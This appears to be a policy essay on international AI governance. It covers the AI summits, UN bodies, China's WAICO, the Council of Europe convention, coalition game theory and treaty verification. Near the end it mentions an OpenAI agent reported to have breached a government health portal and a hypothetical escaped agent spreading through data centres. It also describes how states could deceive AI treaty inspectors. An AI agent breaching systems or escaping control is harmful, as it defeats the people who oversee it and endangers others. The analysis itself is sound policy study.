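| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No country that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | China, which attended |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | The US and the UK |
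| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, the UK and China | No leading AI power |

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to study the risks together and develop policies suited to their own countries. The more demanding idea that governments should help test new models before release went into a separate statement, which China did not join. The British hosts also commissioned a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The declaration does not name the Hiroshima process and cannot be shown to have drawn on it.

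The firmest promises at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This went further than the G7, which had never said when a company should hold a model back, but each company could choose its own thresholds. Ministers hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready by the next summit, in Paris, but its statement contained none.

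The Seoul commitments open with a list of good practices that closely resembles the Hiroshima Code. The Seoul list includes red-teaming, protecting model weights from insiders, rewarding outsiders who find flaws and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The companies also promised to "work toward information sharing", much as the G7 had asked them to. However, both lists resemble the White House promises of July 2023, so the Seoul list may have come directly from them. In a separate declaration, ten countries and the EU acknowledged the Hiroshima Friends Group, but this gave them no new duties. They also announced the cooperation that led to the network of AI safety institutes.

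France broadened the Paris summit's agenda to include more on jobs, energy use and access to the technology. Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security, and denied that it was following Washington. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. A stronger text might have satisfied Britain, but it would have made the United States even less likely to sign. The signatories listed the Hiroshima process among existing initiatives but did not adopt any of the code's actions.

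The United States did endorse the New Delhi declaration a year later. The text is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading the benefits of AI, so Washington gave up nothing by endorsing it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. No wording in the declaration can be shown to come from the Hiroshima texts or from a bilateral agreement. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of supporters tripled, and catastrophic harm went from being a main subject of the summits to a minor one.

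### Two resolutions at the General Assembly

American governments have sometimes supported work on AI at the UN. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI. The Biden administration drafted it and led the effort to pass it. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the resolution, including China, and it passed without a vote. It encouraged states to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to protect human rights and to help poorer countries use the technology for development.

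China led a second resolution, adopted on 1 July, to help developing countries build AI capacity through training, research partnerships and shared technology. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. China included a call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which it could cite against American chip controls. The United States could accept this because the resolution was not binding. Neither resolution covers military AI.

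The American resolution shows the Hiroshima Code's influence more clearly than any other text that all 193 UN members have accepted. The G7 had asked companies to develop "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms", such as watermarking, "where technically feasible". The Assembly used both phrases, probably taking them from the code, since the United States had helped write the code and led the resolution. But it left out the G7's list of specific dangers. It also addressed states rather than companies, and only encouraged them to act.

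No similar borrowing can be shown in the Chinese resolution. The best example of a bilateral text entering a UN resolution is still the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly noted in 2025.

### The UN's scientific panel

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

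The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. According to a UN press release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. Their main task is to summarize the evidence each year in a report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

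The United States opposed the panel even though its reports are not binding. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel an overreach and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The panel had not yet published anything, so the objection could not have been to its findings.

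The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, its main argument is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind.

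If two countries hold nine-tenths of that computing power, a treaty without them would not cover most of the dangerous development, however many others signed. The same concentration would also make an agreement easier to start, since most of the restraint would have to come from two governments. The co-chairs drew neither conclusion and declined to make recommendations, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence.

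The UN panel's method is closer to that of the Bletchley summit than to that of the Hiroshima Process. Both the summit hosts and the UN asked independent scientists to summarise the evidence, and Bengio has led both efforts. The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process collects what companies write about themselves. No part of the panel's design seems to come from a bilateral agreement.

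### What the Geneva dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Every UN member could take part. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The United States attended despite its vote against the panel, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

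The session did not produce a negotiated agreement. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the dialogue called for a global governance system, but the calls it describes came from UN officials and individual participants. The resolution provides for a summary of the discussion by the co-chairs, so governments could speak without committing themselves. It also limits the dialogue to civilian AI. Human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent spoke about after the Shenzhen summit, would therefore need a different forum.

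During the preparations, groups disagreed about what the dialogue is for. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Most governments have no advanced AI developers to supervise and may reasonably worry more about having no engineers or data centres. A safety agreement would therefore probably have to offer those governments something besides safety, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered access to nuclear technology.

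Governments also differed on human rights. Scholars writing in EJIL:Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred in their statements to AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. Japan's omission is surprising because it began the Hiroshima process and has signed the Council of Europe's human rights treaty on AI. The scholars thought universal access to the technology was the theme most likely to lead to commitments. They found little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security.

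In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, telling an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". But according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, she also said that countries acting together could shape AI governance before a global framework existed, as coalitions from several regions had done on climate change and human rights.

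A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. The dialogue has no mandate beyond that session, although more than 500 of the submissions asked for it to continue. Nothing published from the Geneva session uses wording or methods taken from the Hiroshima texts. The G7's own leaders had not promoted those texts much either. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts at Evian, three weeks before the Geneva session.

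### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Geneva session opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

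Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed soon afterwards, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) ("China is the first country to ratify the creation of a World Organization") reported on 9 November that China had ratified the agreement. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November.

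The date the agreement enters into force is less certain. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) ("Russia becomes a co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization") gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, which may be a mix-up. It also names China as the depositary.

The organisation's aims are broad. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services, and Xinhua mentions AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. In 2025 a Chinese official said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China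 to Counter Western Dominance*. The founding agreement is a treaty and needs ratification or acceptance, but the organisation's published aims set no limit on what a member may build or use.

No G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories (The Business Times, *Waico*, 2026). Participants in a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called the organisation "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said few African countries had joined. The first criticism is fair so far. The second is not, because ten of the original 29 were African countries, according to the news site Arab48 (2026), and Togo and Sudan signed later. The Hiroshima Friends Group had far fewer African members in October 2025.

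China may be attracting these governments because it offers what they asked for in the UN consultations. Chinese companies also publish powerful models that anyone can download, so the offer of access is more believable than a promise of future training courses. If the organisation later writes guidelines on testing or incidents, its members might adopt them to keep this access. No such guidelines have appeared, and nothing in the stated aims can be traced to the Hiroshima texts or to the talks between China and the United States, which the two governments have kept separate.

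### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only treaty in this group that sets binding rules on the use of AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. All 46 members negotiated it, along with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Australia. China and India did not take part.

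Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects principles such as privacy, equality and accountability. According to the Council of Europe, they must also assess risks to human rights and democracy, give affected people enough information to challenge a decision, and make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine. Authorities must be able to consider bans on particular uses. A conference of the parties will make recommendations and review how governments carry out the treaty, but it will have no power to punish them.

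The treaty's exemptions are wide. Suppose a government gives the same AI model to three agencies. The welfare office uses it to decide who receives benefits, so the treaty applies and a rejected applicant must be able to complain. The intelligence service uses it to protect national security, so the government need not apply the treaty, although it must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The army uses it to select targets, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all. Research and development are also exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore develop a model that can provide dangerous information about pathogens without the treaty applying before its release.

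Governments must also choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to private companies directly or take other measures that serve its purpose. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would meet this duty through its AI Act, but it has since postponed the act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, so part of its implementation of the treaty will be late.

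The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch government register Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*: the EU, fifteen European countries outside it, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May, and it does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

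Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) ("Easy to sign, harder to keep") attributes the delay partly to the work of approving a treaty at home. It also draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it has the form of binding law but so far serves mainly to signal support. A government gains a good reputation as soon as it signs, but if it ratifies, a conference of other governments also interprets its duties. The delay also keeps out countries that did not help negotiate the treaty, because they can join only after it enters into force, and then only if every party agrees to invite them.

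The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the G7's Hiroshima principles and code among seven sets of texts that negotiators took into account, and says that elements of the G7 leaders' statements and the Bletchley Declaration inspired the negotiations. It does not acknowledge any bilateral agreement. This is better evidence of the G7's influence than a few similar words would be, but it does not show which provisions came from the G7. The report is more precise about the definition of an AI system, which the drafters took from the OECD. They had good reason to borrow little from the Hiroshima Code, because it covers how developers should handle dangerous models, while the convention covers how states should protect people's rights.

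### Who takes part now

Repeating the advisory body's count with the same seven initiatives would show little change, because most were single declarations with fixed signatories and the drafting of the European convention is over. The newer forums give a better idea of what has changed.

If 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none of the seven, only 75 took part in at least one. Nearly 170 countries attended the Geneva dialogue, so at least ninety or so of the 118 must have been there. Many more countries can now speak, but attending a meeting is not the same as joining an agreement. Many of the 118 could now also join the Friends Group or WAICO, though WAICO has no rules yet.

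Some governments have avoided choosing between the camps. Brunei and Indonesia belong to both the Friends Group and WAICO. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group formed to secure chip and AI supply chains.

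## Four routes from the existing agreements to a multilateral one

The UN forums have brought many more governments into discussions of AI, but no forum has yet turned a small AI agreement into firm duties for many states. Four of the small agreements are still plausible starting points for a multilateral one. Here are the answers to the four questions for each agreement.

| Agreement | Who is bound? | To do what? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
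|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | Companies that choose to follow it, none of them legally | Eleven actions, mostly without thresholds | The OECD checks that reports are complete, not that they are true | Possible removal from an OECD web page, for misreporting |
| AI safety institutes' agreements | Governments or their testing bodies, politically | Share methods and run some joint tests, as far as laws and contracts allow | The partners themselves | Nothing stated; a partner can stop cooperating |
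| Lima statement | The US and Chinese governments, politically | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody | Nothing stated |
| US-China incident channel | The US and Chinese governments, politically | Set up a line for AI incidents | Each side can see whether the line works, but not what the other leaves unreported | Nothing stated |

None of these agreements provides for outside inspection, and a government that broke its commitments would lose little except goodwill. The incident channel would be more dependable if the two governments promised to use it.

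The Lima statement has a different weakness. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that neither government's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other doing the same. Promises like this spread easily because a third government can make one regardless of who else has. It is much harder to obtain a promise that a government will keep only if others do too, such as delaying a powerful model until foreign experts have tested it.

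### Widening the Hiroshima group

The Hiroshima process already has a code, a questionnaire and seventy supporting members, so states could build on it. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes it as a flexible way for countries that are still building AI institutions to align with shared principles before they regulate. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also propose strengthening the code with a common vocabulary, better risk management, harmonised standards for each stage of an AI system's life, redress for people whom AI harms, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI. The guidelines might make the most difference, because they would let governments make commitments about their own conduct.

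Starting with a broad group and weak duties has a respectable precedent in human rights. In the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026), a legal scholar in Singapore, notes that human rights norms grew this way during the twentieth century, as governments deliberately began with commitments that put broad participation ahead of deep obligations.

However, the seventy members joined a group that imposes almost no duties on them. If the G7 added substantial ones, some members would probably ignore them, and others would ask why seven rich countries should write the rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in recent AI summits and agreements. "Global Majority" refers to the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most of the world's people live. A Chinese-led critique,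 the Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), goes further and complains of exclusive rules made by "small cliques".

The G7 could address some of these complaints by giving the Friends Group a say in the next version of the code and letting willing members accept firmer duties first. For example, a dozen governments might require their leading developers to file the OECD report, while reporting stayed voluntary in the other member countries. This would improve on voluntary reporting, but it would not bring in China, which is unlikely to endorse a text that its main rivals wrote without it.

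### Starting with the United States and China

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that a global conversation needs the United States and China "to build the foundation for everyone else". It accepts that the two countries cannot make AI safe on their own, since some measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to happen everywhere. The argument for starting with them is stronger because they hold so much of the world's computing power that an agreement between them would cover most of the dangerous development from its first day.

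The most ambitious published version is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which the two governments would lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing towards superintelligence. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each could gather its own information on the other's compliance. The council could later admit other states, most likely those with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The drafters want few parties because a small group can respond and adapt faster.

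*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, suggests several smaller steps instead, including an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the Lima statement.

Chinese officials treat talks with Washington as compatible with a worldwide agreement. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described the new dialogue that way while calling for the UN to have a central role. The World Internet Conference is less welcoming, complaining that bilateral agreements have weakened the openness of international rules.

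The two governments may not be able to agree on anything worth opening to other states. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reasons to keep racing.

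One reply is that the two governments could start by showing each other more of what they are doing and leave restraint for later. A column in Jewish World Review argues that trust is unrealistic but "mutual visibility" is possible. It reports that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The columnist thinks Chinese officials already take the risks seriously, and that the difficulty is persuading them that "safety" is not another name for holding China back. McGuire also thinks talks could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has suggested that talks might cover two risks that benefit neither government: AI agents nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

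Another worry is that the United States and China might agree on a text that keeps other countries from ever building competitive models, and justify it as a safety measure. Those countries would have good reason to ask for something in return before they joined, as non-nuclear states did with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Turning shared tests into standards

Governments could turn the testing methods in the institutes' agreements into an international standard instead of adding countries to those agreements. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gives several reasons to expect such standards to spread. National regulators would not have to work out on their own which safety rules they need. Governments would feel some pressure to adopt what others had adopted, and later negotiations would run more smoothly because the parties already used the same methods.

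Standards would have more force if somebody checked national regulators against them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the UN's agencies for aviation and shipping already do something similar by monitoring whether countries have adopted good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and others that applies the idea to civilian AI under the name "jurisdictional certification".

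If Brazil applied for a certificate, the examiners would check whether Brazilian law requires tests before release, whether the regulator employs people who can run them, and what it does when a model fails. They would not need to test every Brazilian model. Other governments might allow exports of chips or advanced models only to countries that held a certificate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises the possibility that future rules will limit access for countries with inadequate governance, and proposes help for countries that want to meet the standard.

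*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a longer sequence: strong domestic regulation, an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, an agreement on secure chips, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train the most advanced models. The paper says governments will not do all of this at once, and recommends small steps that build on current work. The partnership fits awkwardly with the rest, however, because China would have little reason to accept inspections if the most powerful models belonged to an American alliance.

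China's exclusion is already a problem for the tests. The World Internet Conference complains that few countries take part in joint assessments of the most serious risks, and that only those countries share the standards and procedures. The American institute's stated aims in the network also give Chinese regulators little reason to adopt its methods.

But anyone can use a published method without joining the network. A Beijing laboratory could run the network's mathematics test on the same open model and publish its score. The World Internet Conference has also called for shared testing platforms, common datasets and a library of tools for regulators that cannot build their own. Chinese and Western proposals are therefore largely similar, and differ mainly on who should be in charge. Certification is harder to share because it needs a body whose judgement both Washington and Beijing would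 accept.

### Negotiating at the UN from the start

The World Internet Conference report makes one of the fuller cases for the UN. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it, and the contributors include people from Brazil, Sri Lanka, the Arab ICT Organization and Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The report proposes a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly to set standards, coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI and exercise some powers of oversight. Conventions could gradually add binding duties.

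Under their plan, experts would handle routine risks, specialised organisations would handle risks in particular sectors, and senior government leaders would handle the most serious ones when necessary. In an emergency, countries would follow agreed procedures to suspend a risky experiment, halt the release of a model or freeze financial flows. These powers go far beyond anything in the four existing agreements. The report does not explain how the UN would force the United States or China to halt a model.

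States that want to proceed gradually usually use a framework convention, in which they first accept general duties and set up institutions, then add detail in later agreements called protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue for a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations on issues where states already agree. Human control over nuclear launches would be a natural candidate for such an obligation. They concede that a framework convention is imperfect but think it may be the most tractable option.

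*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) outlines a convention covering the sharing of AI's benefits, its global risks and who should make decisions about it, with a separate protocol for severe risks to public safety. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposes using the existing UN dialogue to produce a single framework text with annexes rather than another declaration of principles. Such packages suit the UN because governments without AI developers could get help building capacity under one part while accepting safety duties under another.

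*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already proposed starting modestly, with an international organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and gain regulatory powers as support grew.

Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's own advisory body on AI, is sceptical. He writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" when governments discussed ambitious institutions at the UN in 2024. He also points out that private firms make most of the important decisions about advanced models. In the Global Digital Compact, states promised to bring their own laws into line with international law but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. American opposition adds to the UN's difficulties.

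Supporters could reply that a treaty can begin without the most reluctant power. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) notes that the Council of Europe's conventions are open to non-member states and can therefore have global reach. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wants the European Union to lead a new organisation. Either approach could produce a decent text, but without the United States and China it would fail to address most of the danger.

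A better argument for beginning now comes from Chesterman's own account of history. He thinks major changes in global institutions require a crisis, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each required a world war. If he is right, having already worked out a draft would let diplomats act much faster after an AI disaster.

### The case for having no multilateral agreement

The Trump administration comes closest to arguing that the world needs no multilateral agreement on AI. Its officials fear that global rules would slow American companies and give authoritarian governments a say over them. A practical argument for their position is that a few states already have considerable power without a treaty. Chesterman gives the example of American export controls on chips.

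Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the case for a framework convention, makes a milder argument in a 2025 book that Chesterman reviews. Maas does not oppose agreements, but he rejects the search for a single design. He argues that overlapping institutions can try different rules and learn from one another, and that countries with different values can each find arrangements that suit them. Chesterman adds that existing law can handle much of the problem, since governments can apply their human rights and product liability laws to bias and unsafe products. He sees a narrower gap at the global level, where there are no red lines on AI that people cannot control or contain, and no rules for tracing an AI system's actions to a person, company or state.

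This is a good argument against a comprehensive treaty but a weaker one against a narrow treaty, because national rules do not solve the problem of rivalry between states. National policy can also change quickly. The Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce them. A treaty would not have made the policy permanent, as the two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement show, but it would have made the reversal more visible and harder.

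### Why small groups may stay small

Each route assumes that governments outside an agreement will eventually want to join. The economist Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties gives a reason to doubt this. No authority can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving. Economists call a group stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, a definition that VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* traces to earlier work on cartels.

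*International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* (Kolstad, 2014) describes a simple version of Barrett's model. An AI safety example could have ten identical states, each of which can contribute, perhaps by delaying risky models until testers have examined them. A state that contributes gives up 10 units of benefit, and every state, including the contributor, gains 4. A state acting alone would lose 6 overall, so it does nothing.

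| Members contributing | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | Is the group stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 | No, both would stop contributing |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | No, a member gains 12 by leaving |
| 10 | 30 | No outsiders | No, a member gains 36 by leaving |

Three members each contribute 10 and receive 12, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other two would each receive only 8 for their 10, so they would stop contributing and everyone would end up with nothing. Members stay to avoid this collapse. A fourth state gains 12 by staying out. If it joined, it would contribute 10 and receive 16, for a net gain of only 6, so it doesn't join. The ten states together gain 90, but they would gain 300 if all contributed.

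In general, the stable group is the smallest one whose members gain if they all contribute. Here that is 10 divided by 4, which is 2.5, rounded up to three. If a contribution gave each state only 1.2, the smallest such group would have nine members, and each would gain only 0.8. A large membership can therefore be a sign that the members had little to gain. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls it "an important yet depressing result" that cooperation is often harder when it would achieve the most.

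Real agreements are often larger than this. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 members. He suggests that agreements can hold more countries if they limit emissions but leave investment in clean technology to each member. If a country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. They then invest less, because a country with more clean technology would have to cut emissions further in the next deal. The threat of that lost investment makes staying out less attractive. It is unclear whether AI agreements could work the same way, since none yet sets limits that members could renegotiate.

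States also deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later. Barrett accepts that this can sustain full cooperation between two patient states. It may not do so among three or more, because they can renegotiate and are tempted to forgive a cheat when punishment would hurt them too. This partly supports starting with the United States and China, but it also suggests that opening their agreement to other states could make it harder to enforce.

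### What members could keep for themselves

Barrett's model also shows how a group could grow. With *k* members, an outsider gains 4*k*. If it joins, it gains 4(*k* + 1) − 10, which is always 6 less. A benefit reserved for members and worth at least 6 would therefore make joining worthwhile for the fourth state and for every later one. (At exactly 6 the state would be indifferent, so a little more would be safer.)

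The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, worked partly this way. Its parties threatened to ban trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed out, and they helped pay poorer members' costs. Barrett stresses that the threat had to be credible, since trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them. It was credible mainly because production would otherwise have moved to non-members and undone the parties' work.

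Access to the best AI models is the most promising equivalent. The American restriction of June 2026 showed how much allies value it, and some might well value it more than what they would give up by joining. But the threat to withhold access would cost American companies sales, and it would be weakened by the powerful models that Chinese developers give away. Access would also do little to attract China, which has its own models and might care more about customers. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes that American cloud companies and model libraries should host foreign open models only if they have passed a US safety certification. A Chinese developer that wanted American users would then have a reason to accept the tests, even if its government had not joined any agreement.

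Testing methods make a poor reward for joining, because a method becomes a standard only if everyone can use it. Members could instead share training, help from experienced testers, and the results of tests on unreleased models only with each other. The training and help might be valuable to a small country with no testing body, but would be much less valuable to France or Japan, which can already run the tests.

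Warnings are valuable to almost every country, because even those with no part in the dispute between Washington and Beijing can suffer an incident. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. But a threat to withhold warnings from non-members isn't very credible. If an escaped agent were spreading through Brazilian data centres, members would warn Brazil even if it hadn't joined, because they would want it to shut the agent down before it reached them. They could reserve technical advice and a guaranteed response for members, but these would be worth less than the warning.

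### States are not identical

Barrett's simple model assumes that all states are alike, which is badly wrong for AI. A country with no advanced developers gives up almost nothing when it promises to control them, and its promise protects nobody. A hundred such members would change the total risk very little. If the United States left, the agreement could collapse no matter how many others remained. Kolstad allows for countries of different sizes and finds that size does not alter the incentive to join, but that a group of large countries achieves more than a group of small ones.

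His result assumes that a country's costs and benefits keep the same proportion as it grows. In AI, the leading country also gives up its chance of winning the race, which the others do not have. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how built-in features of AI chips could support treaties, finds that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might prefer an agreement, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks catastrophe is.

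A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth nothing. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the race ends in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.75 = 0.9, so the leader should sign. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08, so it should refuse. The other side could still persuade it to sign with concessions that raised the value of the agreement to 1.1.

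An American president who doubts the danger might refuse terms that a more worried one would accept, even if China behaved the same way. An agreement may also have to favour the country that is ahead at first, which would be hard for China to accept and even harder to defend at the UN as a deal between equals.

The outsiders in Barrett's example are also harmless, since they only benefit from what the members provide. In AI, while the members limit their own models, an outsider might overtake them, so the reward for staying out could be much larger than in the example. A small group that limits its models therefore needs to include every serious competitor and have some way of knowing what they are doing.

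### The verification problem

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that rivalry between states could make verification crucial to any agreement that limits advanced AI.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size until foreign experts had tested the previous one. The experts would first need to know where each country keeps its large stocks of advanced chips. They would then have to find out what the chips were being used for, since the same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Finally, they would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer went on to use. A government could cheat at each stage by hiding a data centre, splitting a training run among several sites or giving the experts a weaker model to test.

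*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on such deception, because a secret lead could be so valuable. Verification also creates dangers, because an inspector who can see enough to identify a training run may also see valuable designs or learn where to attack a data centre. If the host country hides those details, the inspector may miss a violation.

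No single verification method is likely to be enough, so researchers are looking for combinations, such as features built into chips, monitoring devices, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of verification. It warns that it is still unclear how to combine methods so that they cover one another's weaknesses without creating new ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of earlier security agreements, lists verification among the problems that still need work, along with how to respond when a state breaks the rules.

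Some promises need much less of this. A government can see whether another has published its testing methods or answered a test call. It can't be sure of receiving every warning, but an agent that attacks a foreign hospital leaves evidence, and investigators may later discover that another government knew and kept quiet. Limits on training need the most, because a violation might remain secret until it was too late to respond.

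### Where the routes really differ

The routes overlap a good deal, and governments could follow several at once. For example, an incident report that the United States and China designed could become an international standard, and a UN convention could later adopt it. But the routes differ in four ways that governments would eventually have to face.

The four routes differ most in whether they include China. China is a founding party on the bilateral route and actively supports the UN. It belongs to neither the Hiroshima group nor the institutes' network, and would have to join either one under rules its rivals had written. That may be tolerable for a standard on how to report test results. But if a commitment would slow a country down, leaving China out would probably keep the United States out too, because Washington would not accept a limit that did not bind Beijing. The UN route has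 the opposite problem, since China wants to take part and the present American government does not.

The Hiroshima group and the standards route mostly avoid the verification problem because they require little of states. A US-China agreement on training would need verification, but only two governments would have to approve the inspectors and trust them with secrets. A UN agency would bring in staff from many countries, which might make its findings more credible to the rest of the world but also make its inspectors less welcome in the US and China.

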